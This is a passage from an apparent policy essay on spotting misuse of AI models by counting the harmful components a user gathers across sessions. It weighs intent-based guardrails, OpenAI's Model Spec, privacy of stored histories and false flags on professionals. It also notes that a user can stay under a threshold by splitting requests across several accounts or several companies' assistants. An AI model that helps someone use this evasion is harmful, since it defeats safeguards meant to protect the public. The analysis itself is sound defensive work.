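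The same outputs can serve harmful and harmless purposes. Isak and Dressman mention that a phishing attack might require a form that collects passwords, an email template and instructions for hosting a web page. Anyone setting up an online shop with customer accounts needs the same three things. Counting how many of them a user has obtained cannot distinguish the shopkeeper from the thief at any threshold, because both obtain all three. Congress faced this problem with cash deposits and eventually made the crime depend on the customer's intent.

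The guardrail that Liao and colleagues use does assess intent, so it may avoid flagging the shopkeeper whose other questions are about stock and delivery charges. But its mistakes can be hard to challenge. Users flagged for holding three of six listed components can dispute the list or a particular mark, but they have much less to dispute if they were flagged because a model classified their questions as suggesting fraud.

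It is probably more sensible to use the count to choose which users' histories to review, and to consider purpose before taking any action against a user. Isak and Dressman lean the same way. They want companies to keep the two signals separate so that each organisation can decide how to combine them. This approach loses some of the appeal of a fixed threshold, because someone would still have to judge each case that the count flagged.

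### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), which sets out how its models should respond to requests, relied heavily on stated intent. The model was to give the formula if a user asked for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, but to refuse if the user said they needed the volume to buy enough explosives. The formula is in school geometry books, so refusing does not keep it from the user. OpenAI's reason for refusing was that helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

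When a user's purpose was unclear, that version told models to assume good intentions and never to ask users their purpose in order to decide whether to refuse. It acknowledged that permitted answers could be misused. For example, a thief could use the answer given to a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. OpenAI called this "an issue of human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and left it to its usage policies, under which it can act against an account. In a passage about text that users supply themselves, it added that the model often lacks the context to judge misuse. Under this approach, adding up a user's permitted answers is mainly a job for the company's monitoring, not the model.

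OpenAI has since revised the document. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update in August 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on October 29. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the basic prohibitions unchanged. In his summary, the new pages tell models to adjust to a user's history without overgeneralising from it, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information.

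This guidance could help a model connect a request with the same person's earlier ones. As these accounts describe it, the guidance relies on the model's reading of the person's intentions rather than on a count of components. It also describes behaviour that OpenAI is aiming for, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that, by OpenAI's own statement, the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

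### Stored histories and linked accounts

To enforce any limit across several sessions, the company must keep some information from each one. Liao and colleagues note that companies already offer assistants that remember past conversations, but they list consent, storage periods and access as unsolved problems for a monitoring system. People tell assistants about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and the AOL search histories show what such a collection can reveal if it leaks. Isak and Dressman write that an assistant's memory would be a convenient place to check for misuse, but that an intruder could also exploit it.

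Magnet could work with less stored information than a search of past questions. In the cake example, the company could delete the conversation and keep only six marks per session, which reveal very little about a person's life. But without the conversation, a reviewer could not check whether a mark was correct, and the company could not apply a new list to old sessions. The marks can also be sensitive. A leaked record that someone holds four of the six components of a weapon could ruin a chemistry teacher who was only preparing lessons.

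Specialists bear much of the burden in any case. The pastry chef who wrote the list would be among the first people the system flagged. Even a quick review means somebody at the company reads her conversations, and a block would shut out many of the people with the best reasons to ask. A company could exempt professionals whose identity it has checked, but it would have to collect still more personal information and trust that none of them is the rival.

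The company also has to decide whose sessions to count together. A user with several accounts has several rows, each of which may stay below the limit. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through details that are harder to multiply, such as payment cards, devices or internet addresses. But this can flag honest people. In the illustration above, an honest user with ten sessions has an 8% chance of holding three components. If ten such users share an office internet address and the company merges their rows, the total covers 100 sessions and the chance of a flag rises to 99.6%. Linking by payment card would cause fewer such mistakes, but people can use free accounts without a card.

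No identifier helps when a person uses several companies' assistants. If a rival obtains two components from each of three companies, each company has a record of only a third of the list, just as each bank has a record of only some of the cash when someone splits deposits among several banks. The companies could pool their marks, which would close that gap for users they could match. But pooling would also create a shared register of what millions of people have asked about, and most of the marks in it would be ones that honest users had picked up by chance.
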